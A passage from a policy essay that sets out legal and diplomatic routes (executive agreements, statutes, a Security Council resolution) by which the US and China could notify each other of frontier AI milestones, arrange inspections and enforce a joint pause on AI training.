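| Human control of nuclear use (Lima, 2024) | Prohibition in a defence act, then a short executive agreement | Congress, then the president | No shared meaning of "human control"; no easy way to inspect the software |
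| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Published joint text, then a treaty or a statute | The president, then the Senate or both houses | Disagreement over scope; Pentagon resistance |
| Multilateral declaration on military AI (2023) | Statute making parts of it compulsory for US forces | Congress | The armed forces' wish for flexibility; China's absence |

AsiaOne reported that Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the military understanding. That may be true of the principle, but it is less likely to hold once lawyers start listing the weapons the understanding covers.

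### A route for each step of the worked example

**Notification** could build on the incident channel. The president would turn the channel into an executive agreement modeled on the 1971 one, include the milestone in its list of events, and use the Defense Production Act to order developers to report. This needs no vote in Congress, and Trump and Xi could start it when they meet in Miami.

**Inspections** would more plausibly develop as the ship searches did, with a general statement followed by a narrow agreement. Bessent expects the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, which would give technical staff on both sides a reason to meet. The president could then agree to visits at government data centres and at private ones whose owners consent. The agreement could include a gentler version of the two-hour rule, under which a government that did not answer a request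 within a week would have to let the inspectors in. Congress would still have to pass the warrant procedure before anyone could enter a private site against the owner's wishes.

There is no quick way to make the **pause** binding. A Security Council resolution could copy the Iran trigger and keep a pause in force until the Council voted to end it, but Russia, Britain or France could then veto the restart of American training runs. Few senators would tolerate that, and Beijing wouldn't either.

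A better sequence would follow the missile law. Trump and Xi, or their successors, would first publish a joint statement that defines the milestone and the compute limit. Congress would then pass a statute that refers to the statement and authorizes the secretary of commerce to order a pause for as long as the president certifies that Chinese developers have stopped too. Passing the statute would take a House majority and, in practice, 60 senators. The two governments could later make the pause binding between them through an agreement that Congress approves by joint resolution. Without that agreement, American developers would still face an enforceable order, and China would have a practical reason to keep its own developers from training.
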